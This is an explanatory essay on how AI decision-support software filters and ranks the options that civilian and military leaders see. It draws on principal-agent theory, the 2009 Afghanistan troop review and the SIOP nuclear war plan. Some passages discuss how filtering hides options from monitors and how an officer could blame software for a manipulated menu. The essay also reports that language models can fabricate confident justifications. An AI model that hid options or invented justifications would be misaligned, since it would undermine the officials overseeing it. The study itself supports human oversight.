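# Human control over AI systems that filter the options officials see

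## How software narrows an official's options

An AI decision-support system is software that gathers information, drafts or ranks options, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Armed forces use such systems to search satellite images, propose targets and draft plans, and civilian ministries use similar software to summarize documents and draw up shortlists. Decision-support software dates from the 1970s, when it relied heavily on intricate decision trees, according to Wood, Robbins and colleagues in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). Developers now train much of it on data instead of writing the rules by hand. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), possible military uses include decisions about whom or what to attack, whom to detain and for how long, and what strategy to follow.

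The spread of these systems matters for civilian control, the rule that elected or politically appointed leaders, not the armed forces, decide on policy and the use of force. A president or minister chooses from a menu, the set of options that reaches them. An option filter is any step, carried out by people or software, that determines which possible actions reach the menu and in what form. If software does more of the filtering, leaders may keep all their legal powers but have less say over what happens.

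That worry depends on a particular view of what a decision is. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) argues that decisions are the outputs of processes, so changing the process changes the decision, just as replacing nutmeg with chili powder changes a dish. On this view, much of the debate about military AI is misleading because it focuses on the single moment when a person approves or refuses the use of force. In military planning, earlier steps already shape the commander's decisions. US Army planners mark out "decision points", the places and times at which they expect the commander to make a key decision. For each one, they usually list courses of action (the alternative plans a staff works out for a commander) in advance, in a table called the decision support matrix. The commander later picks from this table, which other people filled in during planning.

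### Five steps from raw data to the desk

Suppose a hostile state begins stopping merchant ships in a strait, and a head of government asks the armed forces what they can do. One possible answer is a naval blockade of that state's ports. Before the leader can choose it, the blockade has to get through five steps: selecting information, generating candidate actions, scoring them, cutting the list, and presenting what is left.

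Nobody can read everything, so the process starts with a selection. Analysts traditionally sifted reports and images themselves and passed on what seemed to matter. Software now does part of this work. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir, which combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Machine-learning models pick out vehicles and structures in the images, and Palantir says that operators can set rules that trigger an alert. If data on port traffic rank low, the staff may never learn that the hostile state imports most of its fuel by sea, in which case nobody will think of the blockade.

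A low rank can hide information that the system has collected. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, recalls a training exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's surveillance cameras. A role-player left through a side exit with lowered head and a simple disguise, and the system ranked that camera's feed below others with more confident matches. After another sensor suggested that the role-player had left, an analyst found the person by manually rewinding the footage. Talbert offers the episode as an illustration, not as proof. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives a more general reason to expect such gaps: sensor placement and deliberate deception both skew the data that commanders have on friendly and enemy forces.

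The staff develop candidate courses of action from the selected information. In the U.S. Army's *Risk-Decision Methodology*, planners list the risks, rank them, and write a broad "counter" to each, such as a three-to-one advantage in forces or persistent suppression of enemy air defenses. They build the courses of action from these counters, addressing the highest risks first. A staff that sees the crisis mainly as an air-defense problem will therefore tend to produce plans about air defense.

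*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) explains that rule-based systems generate options by applying explicit rules from doctrine and expert knowledge, which makes these systems comparatively easy to interpret. Other systems learn from data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, sketch how a newer one might work. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system pairs available aircraft or other platforms with suitable munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only forces already on station, and gets a revised plan with a larger blast radius and an updated estimate of harm to civilians. The system is fast and useful, but every option in the sketch is a strike. A tool that only pairs weapons with targets cannot propose a blockade, even when there are good reasons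 for one.

Scoring is the most mechanical part of narrowing options. Army staffs compare courses of action in the fifth step of their planning process, commonly using a matrix that assigns each criterion a weight. Captain Jonathan Schropfer warns in *Army Chemical Review* that staffs often weight the criteria improperly and so get incorrect results. Software can do the same calculation with weights that someone entered. If a model instead learned its priorities in training, there may be no written weights to check.

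Suppose the staff have five candidate options and rate each from 1 to 10 on military effect and on restraint, meaning a low risk of escalation. An option's total is its military effect rating times the weight on military effect, plus its restraint rating times the weight on restraint. The two right-hand columns show the totals for the same ratings under two pairs of weights.

| Option | Military effect | Restraint | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
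|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Limited strike | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Large strike | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Show of force | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Cyber operation | 7 | 5 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

Because leaders have little time, somebody then cuts the list to the top three. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the official sees the large strike, the limited strike and the cyber operation. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the official sees the show of force, the blockade and the cyber operation. The official chooses freely in both cases, but whoever set the weights decided which options were available. The blockade scores 6.0 under both sets of weights. It is missing from the first list only because other options scored higher, and a list of four would have included it.

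A small change in the weights can change which options the president sees. At a weight of 0.49 on military effect, the top three are the show of force, the blockade and the cyber operation. At 0.51, the limited strike replaces the show of force. No weighting puts both the show of force and the large strike in the top three, because the show of force appears only at a weight of 0.5 or less and the large strike only above about 0.56. A president therefore could not use this list to compare the mildest action with the harshest, whatever the staff's priorities. Software may also show fewer than three options. In the failure that Talbert calls the triage trap, the system presents a single "best" target, and the commander can only approve or refuse it.

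How the remaining options are presented also affects the official's decision. A human staff chooses the order, the wording and the officer who gives the briefing. The system Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch shows a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and estimates of collateral damage. Wood and colleagues identify framing effects, in which people decide differently when the same facts are worded differently, as a basic difficulty for all decision-support software. In Talbert's example, questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, so approval becomes the default.

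A well-written plan can also hide the fact that nobody has made a choice. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (Denzel, 2026) draws on the use of language models in planning at U.S. Forces Japan, where Denzel is a Marine Corps planner. The models wrote orderly, balanced plans, and Denzel worries that such order hides the question of which objective should take priority when resources run short. An official might similarly see the blockade listed as one of several evenly weighted "lines of effort", with no indication of whether it is meant to replace a strike or to prepare for one.

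### The right to decide and control over the menu

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of these systems, opens with this statement. In the same post, Cooper said that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Under his assurance, a person has the right to say no and answers for the result. But it does not establish who controls the earlier steps, in which options are selected, generated, scored and cut.

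In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a subordinate investigates several projects for a superior and chooses which of his findings to report. The superior can always overrule him, and if she has studied the projects herself, she picks the one she prefers. Otherwise, she does best to approve his proposal, because at least one of the alternatives is very bad and she cannot tell which.

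If the superior is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate's proposal prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. When *e* is 0.9, a superior who is informed 80 percent of the time approves the subordinate's proposal unexamined in 18 percent of cases. If a heavier workload means she is informed only 20 percent of the time, that share rises to 72 percent, even though her formal authority has not changed. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency, both of which war brings, among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates.

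How much the superior loses depends on how closely the two agree. If the subordinate always proposes what she would have picked, she loses nothing by rubber-stamping his proposals. The subordinate in the model has interests of his own, such as a better career or less work, but software can cause the same loss of control without having any. The loss requires only that the proposal can differ from what she would have wanted and that she does not know the alternatives, and a badly chosen weight in the software is enough to make the proposal differ.

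A leader with a veto can send the list back and ask for more options, but to use that power well, the leader needs some reason to suspect that one is missing. This problem differs from automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without the checking that its known error rate warrants. In more severe cases, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people favor a system's recommendation even against contradictory evidence. Talbert cites the crews of Patriot air-defense missiles in Iraq in 2003, who trusted automated threat classifications over contradictory human observations, which contributed to two shootdowns of friendly aircraft. The crews had the contrary evidence and gave it too little weight, whereas an official whose list omits the blockade does not see that option at all. Training in skepticism may lead that official to doubt the limited strike, but it will not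 add the blockade to the list.

### Human staffs filter too

People filtered officials' options long before computers did. An aide who decides which memos a minister reads is filtering the minister's options, and a colonel's sense of what the general wants to hear may influence the general's options more than any matrix does. Software can even be easier to inspect than a colonel's judgment, since anyone with access to a program can read a weight of 0.8 in it. Any special concern about software therefore has to rest on how it differs from human filtering.

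Software differs most obviously from human staff in speed and scale. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. Much else changed between those years, so the ratio is a rough guide to the software's own contribution. Still, a process with 20 people has fewer who might notice that something is missing. Slow planning was also useful. Denzel observes that when a coherent plan took long hours of work, planners had to dwell on the hard issues.

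How opaque a system is depends on its type. An engineer can trace why a rule-based program dropped an option such as a blockade, but a learned model may have no single number that represents restraint. A general can ask a colonel why an option was dropped, and can ask a language model too, but CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications and present wrong information with confidence.

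Many offices also use the same system. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters that direct American operations, held licenses for it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list sharing a common knowledge base as one of the main functions of these systems. Sharing clearly helps coordination, but it may also weaken an old safeguard. Two staffs that work separately tend to overlook different things, so a leader can check one's work against the other's. If both rely on the same model and the same data, both may miss the blockade, and their agreement will look like confirmation. This is an inference from how the software has spread, and offices that hold licenses don't all use it the same way. Users build their own displays and workflows, and the planners in Japan, who had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model through Maven, also experimented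 with a service offering models from several developers.

Those planners also found that software can add to the options an official sees. Because a new draft took almost no effort, they had the models produce several competing accounts of what the headquarters was for, and looked for where each one failed. None could accommodate all of the command's roles without distortion. The planners recommended keeping three separate roles, each with its own missions, rather than offering the commander the best-fitting account or a choice among the leading ones.

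## Monitoring and punishment: the principal-agent account and the 2009 Afghanistan review

The armed forces are the classic case of subordinates who know more than the leaders they serve. A state needs a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask but subordinate enough to do only what they authorize. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* explains that Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls the problem of meeting both needs the "civil–military problematique". In long-established democracies, coups are seldom the worry. *Agency Theory* quotes the historian Richard Kohn, who describes the test in those countries as whether civilians can "frame the alternatives and define the discussion, as well as make the final choice". A president who chooses freely among options that officers wrote meets only the last part of that test.

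Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) applies principal-agent theory to the problem. Economists use the theory to study employers and employees, and others have applied it to public administration. A principal has the right to decide and delegates work to an agent; here, the civilians are the principal and the military is the agent. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate faced no penalty for reporting only the projects he liked. Feaver asks what changes when the superior can check on the subordinate and punish him.

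### Working and shirking

Civilians first decide how closely to monitor the armed forces. The military then decides whether to work, which means doing what the civilians want, or to shirk. Officers who put in sixteen-hour days for a policy the president has rejected are still shirking. Disobedience is the most obvious form, but Owens (2003), in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, also counts foot-dragging and leaks that undercut a policy or the people in charge of it.

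According to Feaver, civilians want two things from the military. They want it to carry out its tasks competently and with full effort, and they want to stay in charge. To stay in charge, they must make the key decisions themselves, those decisions must be "substantive rather than nominal", and they must determine which matters to leave to officers. Control over the options presented is part of staying in charge, so a military could carry out every order perfectly and still be shirking if it had left the president only one real option.

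Officers can easily shirk when they give advice. *Agency Theory* compares the civilian to a car owner who cannot tell which repairs are necessary and has to ask a mechanic who profits from expensive ones. Officers who dislike a proposed mission can exaggerate its cost, and officers who want to lower its risks can ask for overwhelming force. Their motives may be decent, and Feaver assumes that they care about honor and autonomy and prefer policies that do not risk their lives needlessly. But he holds that civilians in a democracy "have the right to be wrong", so steering a president toward a wiser policy still counts as shirking.

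Civilians can monitor the military in several ways. They can select officers carefully, or promise looser supervision to a military that behaves well. They can rely on "fire alarms", Feaver's term for third parties such as journalists, think tanks and rival services that watch the military for their own reasons. They can also use "police patrols", which are checks that civilians start themselves, including audits, hearings and compulsory reports. They can delegate less by writing the strategy or the rules of engagement themselves, or they can take back authority they have given. Feaver considers taking back authority the most intrusive of these steps.

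The punishments range from a private rebuke to budget cuts, forced retirement and courts-martial. Most principal-agent models assume that a principal who catches an agent shirking will punish him. Feaver drops that assumption because officers have public prestige and the moral standing of people who risk their lives for the country. Monitoring is also a burden, and Owens notes that civilians monitor less intrusively as that burden grows, which makes them less likely to notice shirking.

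A simplified inequality, much cruder than Feaver's formal model, shows the military's side of the calculation. The agent shirks when

gain from shirking > P(detection) × P(punishment if detected) × cost of punishment.

Suppose a general would gain 10 units by steering the president toward a favored plan. The president's staff would notice with probability 0.6, the president would then punish the general with probability 0.8, and the general would lose 25 units if punished. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.8 × 25 = 12, which is more than 10, so the general works. If the staff are overloaded and the chance of detection halves to 0.3, the expected loss drops to 6 and the general shirks, although the penalty and the president's willingness to punish have not changed.

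With these numbers, the general shirks when the chance of detection falls below 0.5. At a detection rate of 0.3, even if the president were certain to punish any shirking that came to light, the expected cost to the general would be only 7.5, less than the gain from shirking. To prevent shirking, the president would instead have to raise the penalty above about 42, or choose a general whose preferences were close enough to the president's that the gain from shirking fell below 6.

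Feaver uses this logic to explain American civil-military relations. During the Cold War, as Owens summarizes the argument, civilians and officers wanted quite different things, but officers mostly worked because monitoring was fairly easy and they expected punishment if they shirked. President Harry Truman had shown them what to expect in 1951 by firing General Douglas MacArthur, a war hero far more popular than he was. In the 1990s civilians monitored intrusively, but the military shirked anyway. The two sides' preferences had moved further apart, a 1986 law had strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and officers doubted that President Bill Clinton would punish them. The theory fits both periods, but nobody can directly observe how likely officers thought punishment was, so a historian who infers fear of punishment from good behavior could make the theory fit almost any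 period.

### Professionalism and service culture

Samuel Huntington had proposed a way to avoid most of this monitoring. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), he argued for "objective control", under which civilians set policy and leave military matters to a professional officer corps that stays out of politics. These officers would obey any legitimate government because obedience is part of their profession. *Agency Theory* points out that this argument is nearly circular, because Huntington partly defines professionalism as the obedience it is supposed to produce. Huntington also expected that the United States would have to adopt more conservative values to survive the Cold War. Feaver replies that American society became more individualistic and civilians kept intruding into military affairs, yet the country still prevailed.

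The Gulf War of 1991 came closer to Huntington's ideal than most American wars. According to *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016), General Norman Schwarzkopf went into the cease-fire talks without clear guidance from the White House and with no senior civilian present. He allowed the Iraqi army to keep flying helicopters, which it then used in killing thousands of Shia and Kurdish rebels. Objective control has a similar weakness when the military prepares options for civilians, because if that preparation is a military matter, civilians have no grounds for examining it until the options arrive.

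Feaver's theory still depends on something like Huntington's professionalism. He concedes that civilians can punish a military only if it is willing to accept punishment, and he doubts that his theory applies unchanged where officers lack that commitment. He treats honor as one of the preferences that make officers less inclined to shirk, so it lowers the gain from shirking in the inequality.

Another criticism accepts the principal-agent framework but questions whether the military is pursuing its own interests. According to *Principled Agents*, the four American services tend to interpret ambiguous policies through their own cultures. An Air Force planner and a Marine planner might therefore give a president different options without either hiding anything. The same work distinguishes between the phase when officers advise and the phase when they carry out a decision. Harnly (2021) explains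 in *More Is Not Always Better* that officers have more freedom in the second phase if the policy is vague, delayed, short-lived or hard to enforce. Officers who lose an argument about options may therefore still get some of what they wanted if the final order is loose enough.

The principal may also be divided. When the Air Force proposed retiring its A-10 attack aircraft in 2013, the Obama administration supported the plan and Congress prohibited it. Harnly found that this split gave the Air Force less freedom, because Congress controlled the money. Scholars had expected such splits to give the military more freedom, because it can play one branch off against the other.

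### When presidents punish

Detection deters people only if punishment is likely to follow. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compared two cases in which they saw little doubt that a general had been insubordinate. MacArthur defied Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him. In 1992 and 1993, Colin Powell, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, obstructed Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Powell stayed in office, and Clinton accepted a compromise. Bessner and Lorber link punishment to how much the issue matters to the civilian leader and to whether the military supports punishing the offender.

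Other accounts of the two cases support the second condition. Davidson and colleagues write that losing the military establishment's support contributed as much to MacArthur's fall as Truman's displeasure did. Powell had allies, and according to Payne's *Bargaining with the Military* (2023), he held back-channel talks with Senator Sam Nunn and encouraged retired officers to speak out. Two cases are a small basis for a theory, and Bessner and Lorber derived the conditions from the same cases they use to illustrate them. Payne adds that most shirking is much harder to identify than open insubordination. A president who is given few options usually cannot prove that anyone withheld others.

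A president also takes a political risk by overruling generals who have done nothing wrong. In polls that Payne cites from the Iraq War years, an average of 76 percent of Americans expressed high confidence in the military and 40 percent in the presidency. In another survey, 83 percent of civilians thought a wartime president should basically follow the generals' advice. Payne finds that Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama managed this risk in Iraq in four ways, none of which requires punishing anyone: they deferred to officers, traded concessions with them, went around them to other advisers, or made sure in advance that they would recommend what the president wanted.

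### The Afghanistan options of 2009

In autumn 2009 Obama had to decide whether to send more troops to Afghanistan, where the United States had about 68,000. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there, had written a classified 66-page assessment describing a serious and worsening situation. Obama led 25 hours of meetings on it over three months, according to The Gazette's December 2009 reconstruction, *In review of Afghan strategy, Obama held out for faster surge*.

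McChrystal offered three options: 10,000, 40,000 or 80,000 additional troops. A defense official who took part told The Gazette that the lowest and highest figures were "throwaways". If so, 40,000 was the only serious proposal. A list like this makes the middle option look like a compromise, even though it is in the middle only because of what the staff put on either side of it. In a list of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000, McChrystal's preferred number would have been the highest.

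Officers may build such lists out of habit. *Preparing Senior Officers and Their Counterparts for Interagency National Security Decisionmaking* (Collins 2020) quotes an interview in which General Martin Dempsey, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 2011, described the routine. The staff develop high-, medium- and low-risk courses of action, he said, and then "We pick the middle risk option and execute." Davidson and colleagues found that planners short of time often work out a single preferred course and add less detailed "high" and "low" variants. Commanders understand this routine, but a president who does not may mistake the variants for real alternatives.

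By the meeting on November 11 there were four options. Woodward (2010), in *Obama's Wars*, reconstructs the discussion from notes and interviews with participants.

| Additional troops | Origin | How it fared on November 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 85,000 | Military planners | Obama called it unrealistic |
| 40,000 | McChrystal | The chairman, Admiral Mike Mullen, called it the best option |
| 30,000 to 35,000 | Defense Secretary Robert Gates | Obama called it the 40,000 option without its last brigade, and McChrystal agreed |
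| 20,000 | Vice President Joe Biden and General James Cartwright | Obama called it unrealistic |

"So what's my option?" Obama asked. "You have essentially given me one option." Mullen replied that the military had tried to present a range. Obama insisted that the options were hardly different, and after a silence Mullen said, "Well, yes, sir." He later explained that he had seen no other path.

The 20,000-troop option almost didn't reach Obama. Biden had developed it with Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as a narrower mission of hunting insurgents and training Afghan forces. *Obligatory Bob Woodward Post* (Logan, 2010) reproduces Woodward's newspaper account of what followed. Mullen told Cartwright, "We're not providing that." Cartwright answered that withholding options was not his business, and when Obama heard about the plan, he ordered Gates and Mullen to present it.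 Mullen then used a classified war game, Poignant Vision, to argue against it. Lieutenant General Douglas Lute of the White House staff believed the game was rigged and stayed away. The game was a four-hour seminar without the opposing teams of a traditional war game.

If the account is accurate, Mullen's refusal to forward the plan is the clearest shirking in the episode, because a principal cannot weigh an option that an agent withholds. The rest is more ambiguous, since officers who honestly believed that only 40,000 troops would work might have produced much the same list.

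Obama learned about the gaps through several of the channels Feaver describes. Cartwright offered a competing view from inside the military. Lute and the deputy national security adviser, Thomas Donilon, pointed out privately that the Pentagon had warned of possible failure within 12 months but wanted 15 months to send the troops. The White House budget office estimated that the military's plan would cost $889 billion over a decade. According to The Gazette, at a rehearsal the day before the November meeting, military planners left out the charts showing how long troops would stay. Biden heard about this and made sure that the national security adviser, James Jones, knew the president wanted to see the charts.

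Those charts changed the discussion. One showed the force rising to 108,000 and taking six years to return to 68,000, so Obama would have left office with more troops in Afghanistan than when he took office. He asked for the curve to move "to the left", with troops arriving and leaving sooner. Officers had often said that logistics made a faster deployment impossible, and Jones recalled that everybody had accepted this. General David Petraeus, who oversaw the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, told the president that all the troops could arrive in the first half of 2010. After the meeting, Petraeus asked his logistics staff to find a way to do it.

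Accounts differ on who wrote the final plan. The Gazette reports that military officials drew up options for faster and smaller deployments during the ten days Obama spent in Asia. Gates had promised another option, but Woodward writes that it never came. Obama later acknowledged to Woodward that he had been more involved in designing an option than was probably typical. He also dictated a six-page, single-spaced "terms sheet" for the strategy. Small Wars Journal's *Woodward describes Obama's incoherent "terms sheet"* (2010) likens it to a legal contract. The document makes sense given Harnly's point about vague orders, since detailed orders leave officers less room to regain what they lost in the debate when they carry out the plan.

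The strategy sent 30,000 more troops by the summer of 2010 and set July 2011 for the start of withdrawals. Obama had widened the options mainly in timing and purpose. The number of troops he chose was at the bottom of the range Gates had offered. Even the withdrawal date had a precedent on the November charts, where the curve for Gates's option began to slope down in July 2011.

### Control or capture

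Logan concluded from Woodward's account that the military had the upper hand over the president. Small Wars Journal's *Book review* attributes this to Obama's realization that he lacked the stature to stand up to Gates, Mullen and Petraeus or to replace them. That explanation matches the weak term in the inequality, punishment, because Obama could detect shirking more easily than he could credibly threaten to punish it. Several generals had also argued publicly for more troops during the review, which made it politically harder to refuse them.

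Contemporary press accounts support a more favorable view. Arkedis (2009), in *Weekend Papers Detail White House Afghanistan Review*, concluded from them that the president asked careful questions to redefine the mission. The best evidence comes from a meeting on October 8, when McChrystal presented his mission as "Defeat the Taliban". Officials in Washington objected that this was an open-ended commitment. McChrystal replied that the White House's implementation plan had given him that task, and Jones, who had signed the orders, admitted that McChrystal had read them literally. In Feaver's terms, the general had been working. His large troop request followed partly from the principal's badly written instruction, and the review found the mistake. The administration then narrowed the aim to weakening the Taliban enough that they could not overthrow the government.

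Outside the Beltway's *Woodward* defends even the narrow set of options. On this view, the military leaders saw no honorable option between continuing the fight and retreating, and said so. Advisers do owe a president their honest opinion, and an option they consider hopeless may do harm if it looks feasible on a chart. But this defense justifies Mullen's argument against the 20,000-troop plan better than his attempt to keep it from the president, since he could have passed the plan on with his objections.

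The outcome partly supports the favorable reading, because the mission, schedule and troop numbers all changed under questioning. But the process also depended on luck and effort, since Cartwright had to be willing to disagree with Mullen, somebody had to tell Biden about the missing charts, and the president had to spend 25 hours in meetings. Both versions rely heavily on participants who spoke anonymously and had reasons to make their own side look good.

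Much of the quarrel may have come from different ideas of what an option is. Davidson and colleagues explain that civilians expect to discuss several rough possibilities and settle on a goal as they learn what each would require, while officers expect a goal first and then prepare a detailed plan for reaching it. Each side therefore waits for the other, because the president needs to know what a goal would require before choosing it, and the planners need a goal before they can calculate that. Davidson's earlier article, *Civil‐Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making* (2013), traces the lack of creative options to the planning process itself, and Dempsey cited her work when he described civilians and officers as "just hardwired differently".

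In planning doctrine, options are different ways of reaching one goal, but a president may want options that lead to different goals. The four plans of November 2009 could therefore look like a range to Mullen and like a single choice to Obama. Dempsey later gave civilians something closer to what they had been asking for in a public letter to the Senate about Syria, which set out five military options, each with its own end state, costs and risks. None was a quick solution, but readers could compare them. The letter drew on two years of continuous planning, so presidents cannot expect a set of options like this at short notice.

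This explanation weakens the case for treating every narrow set of options as shirking. It also suggests a remedy other than punishment. A president who asks for different goals, not just different troop numbers, may get a wider range of options from the same officers.

### The same assessment with AI analytics

In *The New Unequal Dialogue*, Echevarria (2020) imagines how this dispute might go if the military had software on its side. The title comes from Eliot Cohen, who describes strategy-making as an "unequal dialogue" in which officers speak frankly and civilians have the final say. Echevarria argues that civilians can overrule military advice partly because it is a matter of opinion. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki told senators that stabilizing Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, the two most senior civilians at the Pentagon, dismissed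 the estimate. It rested on one man's experience, which they could weigh against their own judgment.

He then supposes that McChrystal's assessment had come with AI-enhanced analytics, meaning software that searches past campaigns, war games and simulations for patterns and makes predictions from them. The assessment might have carried the name of a respected analytics organization with a large database of counterinsurgency campaigns. Obama could still legally have refused, but if the 40,000 troops had proved necessary, he would have had to explain why he had ignored both the general and the data. Echevarria expects leaders in that position to defer more often, which would amount to military supremacy in practice. Even flawed software could have this effect if it outperformed human judgment consistently enough for the public to trust it.

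Echevarria calls his article speculative, and its central condition is hard to meet. Counterinsurgency campaigns are few and differ greatly, so they give a model much less to learn from than football games, one of his examples. Better forecasts also would not have resolved Obama's objection in 2009 that a war lasting six to eight years at $50 billion a year was not in the national interest, because software can estimate a war's cost but cannot settle whether the war is worth the money. Analytics might have influenced the public more than the officials in the Situation Room, since a claim that most comparable campaigns with 20,000 troops had failed would have been easy to leak and hard to rebut briefly.

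Civilians could buy their own analytics, and Echevarria foresees an arms race in which each side tries to outdo the other's predictions. For a president, a second system would be another form of monitoring, as Lute's advice was. Poignant Vision, the 2009 war game, suggests how such contests may go. A war game is also a tool for comparing options, and participants disagreed about whether this one was fair before they could discuss its result. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, could recognize the exercise as merely "a good warm-up" because he had once headed the Pentagon's war-gaming agency. A president without an adviser like Blair would have had trouble judging it.

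Outside suppliers would also join what had been a two-way dialogue between civilians and officers. Echevarria predicts that the company with the best forecasting record would become the "Harvard of strategic analytics", expensive to hire and difficult to contradict. Its involvement might weaken the civilians as easily as help them. The Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic made supplier power a practical issue. Officers would face pressure too, since a commander might be censured for losing a battle after ignoring the official analytics, or lose the command for following them blindly.

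### When software does the filtering

In Echevarria's scenario, people still choose the options and use software to defend them. If software chooses the options, Feaver's account of deterrence is hard to apply, because it depends on an agent that expects punishment and wants to avoid it. A ranking program has no career, budget or autonomy to lose, so the punishment term in the inequality is zero, and the expected punishment is zero however good the detection. An office can correct the program, retrain it or switch it off, which may prevent the next error, but the prospect of this does not make the program more careful beforehand. Deterrence has to work through the officers who set the weights, the staff who approve the system, and the supplier who could lose a contract.

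Detection also changes when a program filters the options. Obama learned how few distinct options he had by asking McChrystal whether one was just another without its last brigade. Biden learned of the missing charts because someone who knew about them talked. If a program drops an option before any person has seen it, nobody can answer such a question or pass on a tip. Staff would have to examine the program's records, change its weights or data, and run it again to see which options appeared. That is a police patrol in Feaver's sense, and few political advisers have the skills for it. With the right access, it could also reveal more than questioning a general does, because staff can rerun a program a thousand times.

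Even when monitors find that an option is missing, they may not be able to tell why. Suppose a future planning system shows a president options for 40,000 and 80,000 troops and leaves out 20,000. The cause may be an old database, a badly chosen weight, or an officer who entered an assumption knowing that it would eliminate the smaller force, and the menu looks the same in each case. An honest error can look like manipulation and lead the president to distrust a loyal officer, while an officer who did manipulate the result can blame the software.

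That excuse weakens deterrence even if detection is as good as before. In the earlier example, the general stood to gain 10 from shirking, with a 0.6 chance of detection and a penalty of 25. If doubt about the cause halves the chance of punishment from 0.8 to 0.4, the expected penalty falls from 12 to 6. That is less than the gain of 10, so the general now shirks, just as when the president's staff were too busy to look.

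## The American nuclear war plan, 1960 to 1991

From 1960 a military staff in Omaha, Nebraska, drew up the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which an American president would have used in a nuclear war. It combined the bombers and missiles of the Air Force, Navy and Army in one assault on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The president had the authority to order an attack, but the staff's target lists and damage rules largely determined what kinds of attack he could order. Although the planners worked mostly by hand, they selected targets, scored them and matched weapons to them much as targeting software does now.

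*The Bomb Still Ticks* (Perkovich, 2020) describes a recurring pattern in which a new president hears the plan, recoils from the destruction and orders changes, but the next president finds that the plan is still enormous. Civilians took about thirty years to break this pattern.

### Target lists and damage rules

In the late 1950s several commands planned their own nuclear strikes, often against the same targets. The services disagreed about who should coordinate the strikes, partly because the Air Force wanted control of the Navy's new Polaris missile submarines. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent recalls suggesting to his Air Force superiors that a joint staff write a single plan in Omaha, next to the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles. The services would then not have to settle who commanded the submarines.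 President Dwight Eisenhower approved a joint staff in August 1960, and SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, became its director.

The Air Force had argued that the planners needed powerful computers, which SAC already had, and this argument apparently helped persuade Defense Secretary Thomas Gates. In October a Navy inquiry found that SAC used computers for less than 5 percent of its targeting work. The finding appears in *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr 2004), a collection of declassified documents on the first plan.

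The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the planners in Omaha to target nuclear forces, military and government headquarters, and urban industry, but left them to rank the targets. The planners used a points system to score the value of about 4,100 possible targets in a database, chose some 2,600 installations, and grouped these into 1,060 aiming points. They assigned enough weapons to each aiming point to reach a required probability of damage. They timed the strikes so that the first weapons would destroy air defenses and open corridors for the bombers behind them.

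The required probability of destroying each target greatly affected the size of the attack. If each weapon independently has a probability *p* of destroying its target, then *n* weapons destroy it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The staff estimated that about 75 percent of weapons would reach their targets. Assuming that every weapon that arrives destroys its target, one weapon has a 75 percent chance of destroying the target, two have 94, three have 98 and four have 99.6. A planner therefore assigns one weapon to reach 70 percent, two to reach 90 percent and four to reach 99 percent.

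This simple model matches what Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, in February 1961. York said that lowering the requirement from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force needed, and raising it to 99 percent would double it. So an official who approved a percentage was also deciding roughly how many weapons to use. In an early version of the plan, planners in Omaha required 97 percent for 202 aiming points.

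Other rules raised the number of weapons further. The planners counted only damage from blast and ignored fire and radiation. They assumed that weapons that missed had no effect, although Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, pointed out that "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". When McNamara asked how many weapons the staff would assign to a city like Nagasaki, the answer was three of 80 kilotons each, although the United States had destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 with a single 22-kiloton bomb.

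The whole force would deliver 3,240 weapons. The forces on alert could deliver 1,706 against 725 aiming points. The planners used the same target list whether the United States struck first or retaliated, so in retaliation some weapons might have hit airfields that enemy bombers had already left.

General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, asked whether the president could leave China out if it was not fighting. Power reportedly replied that he hoped nobody would think of it, "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup then complained in writing that the plan departed from a policy Eisenhower had approved in 1959. That policy called for strikes on "selected targets" in the Soviet Union, and in China only "as necessary". The plan contained some language on withholding strikes, but Shoup thought it too weak to rely on.

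### Two early inspections

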